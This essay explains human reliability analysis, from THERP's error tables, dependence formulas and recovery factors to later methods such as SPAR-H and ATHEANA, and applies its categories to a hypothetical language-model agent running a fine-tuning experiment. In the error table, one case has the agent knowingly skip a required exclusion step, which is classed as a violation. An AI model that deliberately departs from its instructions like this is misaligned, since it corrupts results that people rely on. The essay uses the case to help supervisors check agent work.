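# Human reliability analysis and the errors of language-model agents

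## Human reliability analysis and its categories of error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the errors that people could make in a task and estimates how probable each one is. It grew out of American nuclear weapons work in the 1950s and 1960s and became a standard part of safety assessment at nuclear power plants. Analysts have since applied it to air traffic control and the oil and automotive industries. Its categories and probabilities describe human workers, but language models now also carry out long pieces of work, including scientific research. Anyone who relies on the results needs to know what errors to expect from the model, how often to expect them, and how much checking the work needs, just as a plant's designers need to know these things about its operators.

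In HRA, calling an action an error does not assign blame. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, count any action as an error if it exceeds a set limit on what is acceptable. The limit comes from the system, like the tolerance of a machine part. An action that exceeds it is an error regardless of the consequences. An operator who spills coffee in the control room has made an error whether the coffee lands on the control panel or on the floor. Swain and Guttmann call the harmless spill a no-cost error and treat it as a warning. They also expect most errors in a well-defined workplace to come from the design of the work. If a maintenance crew ignores a written procedure, they first ask why, and the reason is usually that the procedure is inconvenient to use.

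Estimates of the share of accidents involving human error vary. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) puts it at roughly 50 to 80 percent of incidents in high-risk industries. *Error* (2013), a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories, gives figures of over 90 percent for failures in the nuclear industry and over 70 percent for aviation accidents. According to the chapter, investigators tend to settle on "human error" when they lack the evidence to blame the equipment, so the percentages partly reflect where investigations stopped.

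### How a human error enters a plant's risk model

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined action on one occasion. Where records exist, it is a fraction:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

If operators misread a certain gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the human error probability (HEP) for that reading is 0.003. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives a range of HEPs from 1 in 100,000 for highly reliable actions to 1.0 for certain failure, with ordinary skilled actions between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Records seldom exist for the rare and dangerous situations that matter most, so analysts often rely on expert judgment.

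These numbers are used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method nuclear engineers use to assess a plant's safety. They map out the sequences of events that could end in an accident and assign a probability to success and failure at each point. HRA provides the probabilities for operators' actions, while those for pumps and valves usually come from engineering knowledge alone.

Suppose a cooling pump fails to start on 2 of every 1,000 demands, and the operator who should then start the backup fails to do so 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen on 0.002 × 0.01 of demands, or 2 in every 100,000. Halving either probability halves that figure, so a plant manager can compare how much better control-panel labels and a better pump would each reduce it.

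*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the steps of an analysis. The engineers who model the plant first pick out the human actions that affect safety-critical equipment. An HRA specialist then visits the plant and has an operator talk through the task until the specialist could perform it, or at least fully follow someone who did. The specialist breaks the task into small steps and lists the likely errors at each one. The specialist then gives each error a probability and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or poor labeling that make an error more or less likely. The engineers enter the results in the plant's fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the smaller failures that could combine to produce it. If an error hardly changes the plant's overall risk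 even when nobody corrects it, the specialist drops it to focus on other errors.

### From weapons assembly to reactors

Alan Swain presented the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in November 1962 at a symposium on human error quantification during the Human Factors Society's annual meeting. Through the 1960s, Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories gathered performance data for the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. Most human factors researchers at the time tested particular designs in order to improve them, whereas Swain wanted to predict error rates in general. Boring explains that Swain therefore had to apply the available findings well beyond the settings that had produced them.

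In 1969 Swain and Jens Rasmussen of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, who later became known for his own theory of human performance, discussed applications to nuclear reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then used Swain's method in WASH-1400, its 1975 study of the risk of accidents at American commercial reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to demand for safety decisions based on explicit estimates of risk. THERP reached its final form in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The handbook supplied models and numbers for risk assessment, and was also meant to help users recognize equipment, procedures and plant policies that make errors more likely.

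Dozens of methods have followed (a 2009 review counted 39), and Boring regards all of them as refinements of THERP or attempts to repair its perceived shortcomings. The NRC now has its own family of methods, called IDHEAS, with a data collection to support it. THERP was still the best known and most widely used method when Boring wrote, fifty years after the symposium.

### The language model as worker

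A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It issues a command to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that executes code, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step, until it produces a final output. A run is one such attempt, from instruction to final output.

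A researcher who delegates an experiment to an agent has to decide how much of the finished write-up to check, since repeating all the work would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Human reliability analysis addresses this problem for human work. Its practitioners split a task into steps, ask what could go wrong at each, estimate how often it will, and put the checks where an undetected error would do most harm. This method looks useful for supervising agents too, and a supervisor can use it without adopting its error rates, which describe trained people in control rooms.

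HRA researchers already use language models to simulate the people whose reliability they are studying. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* uses models to generate imagined trains of thought for human operators, to make up for the small samples available on rare events. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao and Tong (2026) simulate whole teams with several models at once. Neither method estimates the reliability of a model that is doing the job itself.

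An imaginary experiment can illustrate the categories. A researcher wants to know whether a method of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, reduces the number of false answers a language model gives. The researcher tells an agent to test the method on 500 held-out questions, which are not used in training. The agent must repeat the training with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, so that one lucky run can't decide the outcome. It must exclude questions with outdated answer keys from the score, then write up the result.

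### What the worker intended

The most familiar way of sorting human errors comes from cognitive psychology, above all from the work of Donald Norman and James Reason, and it starts from what the person meant to do. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason first asks whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and doesn't count as an error. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did but the person still missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake.

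In a slip, the plan is sound but someone carries out an action wrongly. Reason's example is a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams when the dose should be 0.5. In a lapse, the plan is also sound, but someone forgets a step or remembers it too late, as when a nurse gives a medication late. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble. The physician performs every action as intended and may even do the arithmetic correctly.

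*Error* describes the same division by separating two parts of an intention, the end state a person wants and the means chosen to reach it. In slips and lapses the person departs from the chosen means, while in a mistake the person follows means that do not lead to the desired end state.

The imaginary experiment can go wrong in each of these ways. The agent makes a slip if it plans to use all 500 questions and records that number in its notes, but types 50 in the script that runs the test. With a tenth of the questions, the margin of error around the measured rate of false answers is about three times as wide (the square root of ten), so a real improvement could easily go undetected.

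The agent commits a lapse if it notes in its plan that it will exclude outdated questions, works for some hours on the training runs, and then writes a scoring script that doesn't exclude them. The script marks some correct answers as false because the answer key is old.

The agent makes a mistake in the statistics when it chooses a significance test that treats the 1,500 answers from three seeds and 500 questions as independent. The models from all three seeds answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model will probably be hard for the others, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is. The error is in the choice of test, which the agent then ran as intended, without a typing error or a forgotten step.

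A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or an instruction, though HRA analysts usually don't take it to imply bad faith. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage from their analysis and assume that plant staff act in what they believe to be the plant's interest. On this assumption, employees depart from standard procedure because another way seems safer, cheaper or quicker, or because the prescribed step seems pointless. Swain and Guttmann mention operators who deliberately loosen the tolerances on equipment because management has punished them harshly for reactor shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary. They treat this as an operator error caused by the situation, and as a fault of management. Violations also overlap with mistakes. Reason observes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

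The scheme depends on intention, as the missing exclusion shows. If the agent forgot the step, it made a lapse. If it meant to apply the exclusion but filtered the wrong file, it made a slip. If it left the outdated questions in because it believed that they would affect both versions of the model equally and so cancel out, it made a mistake, or a violation if it also knew that the instruction required the exclusion. The score is wrong by the same amount in each case. An investigator can ask a human worker what happened, but working out an agent's intention from its output is much harder.

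### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen's theory adds a second distinction, based on how much conscious control a task demands. Skill-based behavior runs smoothly without conscious attention, as when a practiced typist types without looking at the keyboard. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a rule learned from a written procedure, instruction or experience. In knowledge-based behavior, no rule fits, so the person has to reason slowly, one step at a time, from goals and an understanding of how the system works.

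Slips and lapses belong mostly to the skill-based level. They are errors of people who know what they are doing, so according to *Error*, the chance of a slip at a particular task rises with proficiency. Novices make more errors in total, but mostly from lack of competence and in unpredictable forms. As they improve, the work demands less of their attention, and a larger share of their remaining errors are slips.

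Reason estimates that in about 40 percent of absent-minded slips, a strong habit intrudes into a situation that calls for something else. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck, and six people died. At the inquest he said it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

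Mistakes occur at the two higher levels. People make rule-based mistakes when they misapply a good rule, like a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the signs of meningitis. They also make them when they apply a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box had developed a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Failing to apply a good rule is a third kind of rule-based mistake. Knowledge-based mistakes arise in new situations, where people have no rules left to apply and learn largely by trial and error. Reason's medical example is a junior doctor who doesn't adjust an antibiotic dose because they don't know that kidney disease calls for a lower one.

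The agent's choice of statistical test would count as a rule-based mistake, because the agent applied a good rule where it didn't fit. The test is sound for 1,500 answers to 1,500 different questions. If no standard test had existed for the experiment's data, and the agent had devised a faulty one, the mistake would have been knowledge-based.

Reason sees one pattern behind nearly all these forms of error. When inattention, forgetting, ambiguous evidence or a gap in knowledge leaves a mental process incompletely specified, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the general context. The habit persists because such responses are often right, and when they are wrong, the errors take recurrent and fairly predictable forms. HRA depends on this regularity, because analysts could not assign probabilities to errors that took no recurrent form.

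### Omission and commission

THERP, the founding method of HRA, sorts errors mainly into omissions and commissions. An omission is a failure to perform a required action, while a commission is an action that someone performs wrongly or that nobody required. THERP used these categories before Norman and Reason published the work that made the psychological terms "slip", "lapse" and "mistake" standard.

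Swain and Guttmann give a slightly finer list of five errors: omitting a task or step, performing it incorrectly, introducing an act that should not have occurred, doing things in the wrong order, and doing them too early or too late. The last three are technically commissions too, but Swain and Guttmann list them separately because their causes often differ.

All five categories describe how what someone did differed from what the system required, regardless of what the person was thinking. For this reason, *Error* calls omission and commission descriptive terms, whereas "slip" and "mistake" imply something about the cause. The table compares the two schemes for the imaginary experiment.

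| Event in the experiment | By omission and commission | By intention | Rasmussen's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent types 50 for 500 | Commission | Slip | Skill-based |
| It forgets the required exclusion | Omission | Lapse | Skill-based |
| It wrongly believes that the outdated questions cancel out, and overlooks the instruction | Omission | Mistake | Rule-based or knowledge-based |
| It skips the exclusion, knowing that the instruction requires it | Omission | Violation | Rule-based |
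| It uses a test that assumes 1,500 unrelated answers | Commission | Mistake | Rule-based |

The omission/commission scheme and the slip/lapse/mistake scheme do not translate into each other. Not all omissions are lapses, because Reason traces omissions to four different stages of an action. A person can disregard a step when forming the plan, forget it while holding the plan in memory, leave it out during execution, or fail to notice its absence when checking progress. Because omissions can arise at all four stages, he expects them to be the most frequent single type of error. Alexander's 1998 thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, classified incidents separately by omission or commission, by slip, lapse or mistake, and by Rasmussen's levels.

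The descriptive scheme suits THERP's purpose because an analyst with a written procedure can estimate, for each step, how likely the operator is to omit it and how likely to do it wrongly. This requires no theory of what the operator was thinking, and any observer who knows the procedure can record errors in those terms. The scheme would also be useful to someone supervising an agent, who can inspect the agent's commands and outputs but not its intentions.

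The commission rows of the table show a drawback of these categories, because the typing error and the unsuitable statistical test have the same label but need different checks. Comparing the script with the instruction reveals that 50 should have been 500, but it can't reveal that the test is unsuitable, because the instruction didn't name one. Finding that error takes a reader who knows some statistics and asks whether the method suits the data.

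Human reliability analysis also has difficulty with acts that nobody asked for. Swain and Guttmann call these acts its weak link, because no analyst can foresee every harmful thing a person might add to a task. In practice, Bell and Swain consider them only occasionally. In their account, an analyst may predict that an operator could pick the wrong switch on a crowded panel, but usually won't predict which one or how the plant would respond.

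### Wrong decisions in THERP

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) argue in *INTENT* that THERP's errors of commission include only errors of selection and execution. For example, an operator might grab the control next to the one they meant to turn, misread a display, or do the right thing at the wrong moment. THERP leaves out what the paper calls errors of intention, in which the basis of the error "lies more in the thinking than in the doing". Its examples include deciding to work outside the procedures, applying a rule of thumb where it doesn't belong, and misunderstanding how parts of the system affect one another.

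The accident at Three Mile Island had already involved an error that doesn't fit a list of selection and execution errors. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water, but the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer, was rising. The operators' naval submarine training had stressed the danger of a rising level there, so they switched off a safety system to keep the pressure from climbing, and the core overheated. They found the switch they intended and operated it correctly, but their action did much to turn a malfunction into a meltdown.

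Gertman and colleagues looked for data on such errors in a computerized bank of human error and hardware failure rates for the nuclear industry. They found many errors of commission but none of the intentional type. They also reviewed more than 250 incident reports that plant licensees filed between 1985 and 1990, and kept those in which staff had meant to do what they did. They used both sources, along with two structured procedures for finding ways a task can go wrong, to draw up a list of twenty errors. In one, a crew notices the symptoms of a fault but misinterprets them. In another, a crew facing several faults solves the minor one. In a third, quality checkers tolerate a discrepancy.

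Seven human factors specialists then estimated the probability of each error twice, once for the best conditions they could conceive of and once for the worst. For noticed but misread symptoms the combined estimates were 0.0042 and 0.10. For the tolerant checkers they were 0.0012 and 0.12. An analyst who wants a figure for a particular plant rates it from 1 to 5 on eleven performance shaping factors, such as training, workload and procedures. Weights that add up to about 100 turn the ratings into a single score between 100 and 500, and the score picks out a point between the two estimates:

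HEP = exp{ [(ln U − ln L) ÷ 3.29] × Φ⁻¹[(500 − x) ÷ 400] + (ln U + ln L) ÷ 2 }

U and L are the worst-case and best-case probabilities, and x is the plant's score. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles. At a middling score of 300, the first term is zero and the result is the geometric mean of U and L. In the worked example, staff at a plant with lax management improvise calculations instead of using the formulas in their procedures. L is 0.0016, U is 0.047, and the plant scores 257, which gives a probability of 0.011.

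Averaged over the twenty errors, the estimated probabilities are on the order of 1 in 100 under the best conditions and 1 in 10 under the worst. These are well above the usual values for skilled actions, but they apply once a crew is already in a situation that makes the error more likely, and Gertman and colleagues consider such situations infrequent. The estimates are also based on the judgments of seven people, not field data, and Gertman and colleagues advise using them judiciously until such data exist. They make a good case that THERP has a gap, but INTENT is only a provisional way to fill it. It still improves on a cruder shortcut of the time, which set the probability of every commission at a tenth of that of an omission, and the probability of every error of intention at a tenth of that again. Gertman and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that such varied errors had one general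 rate.

THERP's 1983 handbook does model one kind of thinking error, the failure to diagnose an abnormal event, with probabilities that depend on the time since the alarm. Boring adds that the handbook discusses cognition, context and errors of commission, and that later methods expanded on those discussions. ATHEANA, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed around 2000, gives analysts explicit guidance on finding errors of commission. Gertman and colleagues point out, however, that the handbook's diagnosis models don't extend to normal operation, testing or maintenance. Bell and Swain conceded in 1983 that most of the handbook's probabilities concerned rule-based actions and that information on errors of interpretation and decision-making was scarce.

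A plant operator with a good procedure may get through most shifts without making a decision of this sort, but the agent in the imaginary experiment can't get through an afternoon without one. Its instructions fix the number of questions and seeds, but leave it to decide how to train the model, what counts as a false answer, which test to run and how strong a conclusion the result supports. An error in any of these decisions would be an error of intention, the kind for which THERP has the fewest error probabilities.

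## How THERP gives an error a probability

THERP is most useful where a written procedure leaves the worker little to decide. The analyst lists the possible errors, adjusts each one's probability for the working conditions, and then accounts for how one error affects another and for the chance that somebody notices an error in time. Bell and Swain demonstrate the process on an emergency procedure for a small leak in a reactor's cooling system. Most of the work takes place in the control room, but one operator has to set valves on three lower floors.

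### From a procedure to a list of errors

In the task analysis, Bell and Swain give each piece of equipment a row in a table. The row records what the operator must do with it, where it is, what would show that the action worked, and which errors are likely. The likely errors depend as much on the layout of the room as on the wording of the procedure. In one step, the operator throttles four injection valves. Colored tape on the panel marks off their switches, so the operator is unlikely to pick the wrong group, but a similar switch sits right beside the fourth one. Bell and Swain therefore list a selection error only for the fourth valve. In the ventilation room, the operator needs four switches among dozens that look alike, and all four get a selection error. Two large valves under a floor grating get none, because there are no other valves there.

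The list also depends on how operators see the work. Operators treat the four injection valves as one task and would forget all of them or none, so the table has a single omission for the group. With four separate omissions at 1 in 100 each, the chance of forgetting at least one valve would be almost 4 in 100. Boring notes that HRA has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, which makes results from different methods hard to compare.

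Some errors lie outside the procedure. The operator on the lower floors acts on an order from the control room, so Bell and Swain include the chance that nobody gives the order. They warn analysts not to assume that people always do what they should. They also advise against dropping an error just because it looks unlikely, since an error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can still add substantially to the risk of system failure. An analyst can keep the doubtful error in the calculation and run a sensitivity analysis, varying the error's probability to see whether the result changes much.

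### The event tree

Next the analyst arranges the errors in the order in which they could occur, as forks in an event tree. At each fork, the left branch stands for success and the right branch for failure. Every probability below the first fork is conditional on the events on the branches leading to it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get that path's probability, then adds the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure to get the total probability of failure.

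In Bell and Swain's example any error counts as a failure at this stage, so only the path without errors leads to success:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The tree for the lower floors has four forks. The control room staff may forget to give the order, and the operator may forget the work on any of the three floors. Each of these errors starts with a probability of 0.01, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. The control room tree has 27 forks. None of its starting probabilities is above 0.01, but the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent.

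### Nominal probabilities

These starting values are nominal HEPs, the handbook's best estimates for errors of a given type under ordinary conditions. To find one, the analyst decides what sort of task the operator is doing and whether the error is an omission or a commission, then looks for the closest description in the handbook's 27 tables. Bell and Swain take these values from the 1983 edition:

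| Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Omitting a step from a written procedure with more than ten steps and no boxes to check off | 0.01 |
| Forgetting one of three tasks given orally | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a graph | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading a value on an analog meter | 0.003 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that only labels tell apart | 0.003 |
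| Choosing the wrong control from a group arranged by function | 0.001 |
| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.0001 |

The probability of omitting a written step depends on the procedure, including its length and whether it has boxes to check off, and not on what the step involves. Bell and Swain use 0.01 both for forgetting to monitor the reactor's temperature and pressure and for forgetting to start cooling the reactor down. For an error of commission, the probability depends on the equipment. For example, a person is ten times as likely to misread a graph as a digital display.

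Each nominal HEP is the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that becomes a normal curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The handbook expresses the spread as an error factor. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th. All the values in the table have an error factor of 3 except the last, which has 10. The HEP of 0.01 for omitting a step therefore has a range of about 0.003 to 0.03. Bell and Swain stress that these bounds reflect subjective judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

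In the handbook, ordinary conditions mean a plant in normal operation with average administrative control and a reasonably comfortable control room. The staff are licensed, have held their jobs for at least six months and aren't wearing protective clothing. If the tables don't contain a task, the analyst can use the figure for a similar one. Two tasks are similar if the person has to do similar things, even when the equipment is quite different.

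The analyst uses the handbook's time-based diagnosis model to estimate how well the control room staff will work out what has gone wrong in the plant. Unlike the handbook's other models, it estimates the staff's performance as a group. Bell and Swain add that some plants have rules for particular emergencies, and that these rules remove most of the initial indecision if operators rehearse them properly. In that case, the analyst mainly has to judge how good the rehearsals are.

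Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, describe a simpler version of the relation between time and diagnosis. It belongs to SPAR-H, a later method that derives its probabilities from THERP. SPAR-H starts from a probability of 0.01 for a failed diagnosis and multiplies it according to the time available:

| Time available for the diagnosis | Probability of failure |
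|---|---|
| Too little | 1 |
| Barely enough, about two-thirds of the usual time | 0.1 |
| The usual time | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the usual time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| Over twice the usual time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.0001 |

A crew with plenty of time is a thousand times less likely to fail than one that barely has enough. No other factor in SPAR-H can lower the probability of failure as much.

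### Adjusting for the working conditions

The analyst adjusts the nominal HEP for performance shaping factors to get the basic HEP. Some of these factors affect only one error. For instance, if a plant's labels are very poor, the analyst moves the probability of choosing the wrong control toward its upper bound. Other factors affect nearly every error in the task. According to Boring and Gertman, THERP has explicit multipliers for stress, type of task and experience, with values of 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10.

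Bell and Swain assume that the operators in their example are experienced but under moderately high stress, because they are following an emergency procedure. This stress doubles the probability of error in step-by-step tasks, such as turning a switch, and multiplies it by five in dynamic tasks, which require someone to keep track of several things or watch a changing indicator. The operator on the lower floors also wears protective clothing, and the heat and discomfort make people hurry, so Bell and Swain double the probabilities for that work again.

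On the lower floors, the chance that nobody gives the order rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the chance of forgetting the work on each floor from 0.01 to 0.04. The two multipliers raise the chance of at least one error from 3.9 percent to 1 − 0.98 × 0.96³, or 13.3 percent, more than triple the earlier figure. Bell and Swain concede that doubling twice is conservative and might be unreasonable in some analyses.

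### Adjusting for dependence

So far the calculation treats each error as unaffected by the others. In THERP, two actions are dependent if success or failure at one changes the probability of success or failure at the other. Boring and Gertman distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In direct dependence, the outcome of one action affects the next, as when failing makes an operator so anxious that they fail again. In indirect dependence, some condition changes how the two actions are related. For example, stressed operators might leave every decision to the shift supervisor, which they wouldn't do when calm. Stress that only raises both error probabilities does not count as dependence.

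THERP divides dependence into five levels. If N is the basic probability of an error, the formulas below give the conditional probability of that error when the previous action has failed. The last column applies them to two people who check the same work and each miss an error with probability 0.1.

| Dependence | Conditional probability | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.1 | Both checkers miss the error |
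|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Suppose each of two checkers, working alone, misses 10 percent of errors. If they are independent, both miss an error 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 percent. Under high dependence, the second checker misses 55 percent of the errors that got past the first, so both miss an error 0.1 × 0.55 of the time, or 5.5 percent. The second checker then catches only 45 percent of the errors the first missed, compared with 90 percent if it were independent.

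In THERP, if a first task fails and a second has low dependence on it, the second fails with probability 1/20 + (19/20)N, where N is its failure probability on its own. This is the result if the first failure makes the second certain 1 time in 20 and has no effect otherwise. The share is 1 in 7 for moderate dependence and 1 in 2 for high dependence. However small N is, the conditional probability can't fall below that share. Replacing a second checker with a far more careful one therefore helps little under high dependence, because at least half of the errors that get past the first checker will still get past the second.

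The formula for high dependence makes sense only if N is the second person's error rate when the first person's error plays no part, which is lower than the second person's overall error rate. Suppose one person errs 1 time in 10 and a colleague errs 1 time in 100 overall. They can both err at most 1 time in 100, but using the colleague's overall rate as N would give 0.1 × 0.505, or about 5 in 100.

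Analysts use judgment to choose the level of dependence. Bell and Swain say that complete dependence and independence are fairly easy to recognize, but the three levels between them are harder to tell apart. They suggest asking whether the situation is much closer to one extreme, and choosing moderate dependence if the answer is unclear. Analysts can also find clues in the procedure. A person who forgets one of two actions in the same step will probably forget the other, and a person who picks the wrong control may do so again when similar controls come up later. In one of Boring and Gertman's exercises, a supervisor reads the procedure aloud while an operator carries it out, and the analysts assign moderate dependence between them.

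The model covers only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. A failure can also make the next one less likely, for instance when a mistake sets off an alarm and the operator takes more care over the next step. An analyst who expects this has to estimate the effect some other way. THERP also applies its dependence formulas only to the steps within one failure in the plant's risk model, whereas later methods usually account for dependence between such failures too.

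### Credit for recovery

An error may do no damage if an operator notices that a valve is in the wrong position or a colleague spots a skipped step. In THERP, a recovery factor is anything that prevents or limits the unwanted effects of a deviation, or gives someone the chance to detect it in time. Bell and Swain's procedure has several. One section begins with a note to go through its steps again after finishing them. In that plant, "verify" means to check a piece of equipment and correct it if necessary. An alarm also sounds when the water in a storage tank falls to six feet, in case nobody has been watching the level.

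Analysts usually leave recovery until last so that they need to consider it only for errors that still matter to the plant's risk. They multiply the probability of each of these errors by the probability that nobody detects and corrects it. ASEP, a simplification of THERP that Swain published in 1987, uses a fixed probability of 0.1 that a recovery fails.

Suppose operators use the emergency procedure 10,000 times and one of its steps has a basic error probability of 0.02. They omit the step 200 times. A checker who misses one omission in ten leaves 20 of them uncorrected. A second, independent checker with the same miss rate would leave 2, but under high dependence the second checker leaves 11. The probability of an uncorrected omission is then 0.0011 instead of 0.0002, so an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

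Repeated checks by the same person raise a similar problem. In Swain and Guttmann's table for inspectors who walk around the plant once a day without a checklist, the probability of noticing something out of place falls from one day to the next. Inspectors are most likely to notice a misplaced valve the first time they see it, so ten rounds by one inspector are much less effective than ten independent checks.

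### Where the numbers came from and how well they predict

Few of THERP's probabilities come from counting errors in nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann drew on plant records, training simulators, process industries, industrial and military data, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Bell and Swain describe most of the estimates as extrapolations from tasks outside nuclear plants that require similar behavior. They say that reading a meter in a chemical works and reading one in a reactor control room may differ only in the name of the facility. This is plausible for meters, but much less so for deciding what an unfamiliar set of alarms means.

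When analysts lack data, they can ask experts to estimate the probability of each error directly or to judge which error in a pair is more likely. These judgments fill gaps in the tables, but they can't serve as an independent test of the method.

Swain and Guttmann claimed only that the probabilities were adequate for judging the relative merits of equipment, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Bell and Swain were just as cautious about the models, which they said "have not been validated in the strictest sense". Boring is more positive, writing that HRA became able to make "plausible and valid predictions" about human error as performance data accumulated. These views can both be right, because an error in the underlying probabilities can leave the ranking of two control panels unchanged if it affects both about equally, even though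 it would undermine a claim that operators will fail exactly 1 time in 1,000.

Simulators allow a more direct check. In one cycle of requalification examinations, licensed operators in the United States failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1 percent. This is of the same order of magnitude as the handbook's figure for omitting a step, so the tables are not wildly wrong for trained people under observation. The figures may not hold in a real accident, when operators know the plant is in danger.

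In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, ran experiments to test whether a crew's chance of responding depends on the time it has. Boring and Gertman report that researchers watched simulator crews from six plants in 117 situations and collected more than 1,000 data points. When time was short, the results supported a strong relation between the time available and the chance that the crew failed to respond in time. They did not support the additional factors the researchers had considered, and the relation appeared to differ between the two main types of American reactor. The experiments therefore support a diagnosis curve that falls with time, but they give less reason to trust multipliers for other conditions or to apply a curve from one type of plant to another.

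### What later methods changed

HRA specialists often sort the methods that followed THERP into generations. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, date HEART to 1986, CREAM to 1998 and SPAR-H to 2005. The second generation is usually said to have given more attention to cognition, context and errors of commission. Boring considers this account too simple because the THERP handbook already covered much of that material, and notes that some second-generation methods have seen little use.

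Some of the changes only reduced the work. A THERP analysis takes a lot of time and requires someone with training in human factors. ASEP needs less detail and fewer specialists. It has three levels of dependence instead of five, considers fewer kinds of recovery, and starts from a basic HEP of 0.03. But its estimates tend to be somewhat high.

SPAR-H goes further and replaces the long tables with two starting values, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst adjusts them for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Analysts can apply this to almost any task, including ones that Swain never described. The simplicity has a cost, because multipliers can produce an impossible result. Suppose a crew has barely enough time to diagnose a highly complex problem and its procedures are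 poor. The multipliers are 10, 5 and 5, so the probability would be 0.01 × 250, or 2.5. When three or more factors make an error more likely, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula:

HEP = (N × F) ÷ [N × (F − 1) + 1]

N is the starting value and F is the product of all the multipliers. With N at 0.01 and F at 250, the result is 0.72. The formula keeps the probability below 1, but that alone doesn't make 0.72 the right figure. SPAR-H uses THERP's five dependence formulas unchanged. It also makes little distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission, so it doesn't help an analyst find harmful actions that aren't in the procedure.

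Other methods concentrate on the thinking that comes before an action. EPRI used data from its simulator experiments to develop one for situations in which time is short. For situations with more time, it developed the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, in which the analyst asks why a crew might misunderstand the plant. The information may be unavailable or misleading, or the crew may overlook it, misread it or pass it on wrongly. Analysts who use either method still use THERP to estimate the probability that the crew then carries out its decision incorrectly, which is the kind of error on which THERP has the most data.

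Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, argued that the performance shaping factors in earlier methods left out cognition. ATHEANA's developers saw context as the decisive difference. An analyst using ATHEANA models how circumstances influence an error, which suits errors of commission in particular, because a wrong action often looks reasonable to the person taking it. At Three Mile Island, the operators' training and instruments both pointed toward the wrong action. A table of nominal rates doesn't include that combination, but an analyst who starts from the circumstances could find it. Boring and Gertman recommend ATHEANA when a SPAR-H analysis needs more detail about what could go wrong.

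In the NRC's IDHEAS methods, the analyst describes how the thinking behind an action could fail and which conditions affect it, then calculates the HEP from both. The data come from a large review of operating experience and research on human performance, inside and outside the nuclear industry. They are broader than the data Swain had in 1983, but analysts must still apply findings from one kind of work to another. Other methods simulate people's decisions and actions as a situation develops, instead of using fixed task lists.

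### Four assumptions behind a THERP estimate

THERP depends on four assumptions about the worker and the work. These assumptions would also have to hold for a language model before anyone could estimate its errors the same way.

1. Each type of task has a nominal error rate. An analyst can take a figure for reading meters from one group of people and use it for another group elsewhere. Individuals do differ, and Kelly and Boring point out that a person's reliability changes over the course of a day. THERP allows for this variation with its uncertainty bounds, on the assumption that the rate stays within them most of the time.

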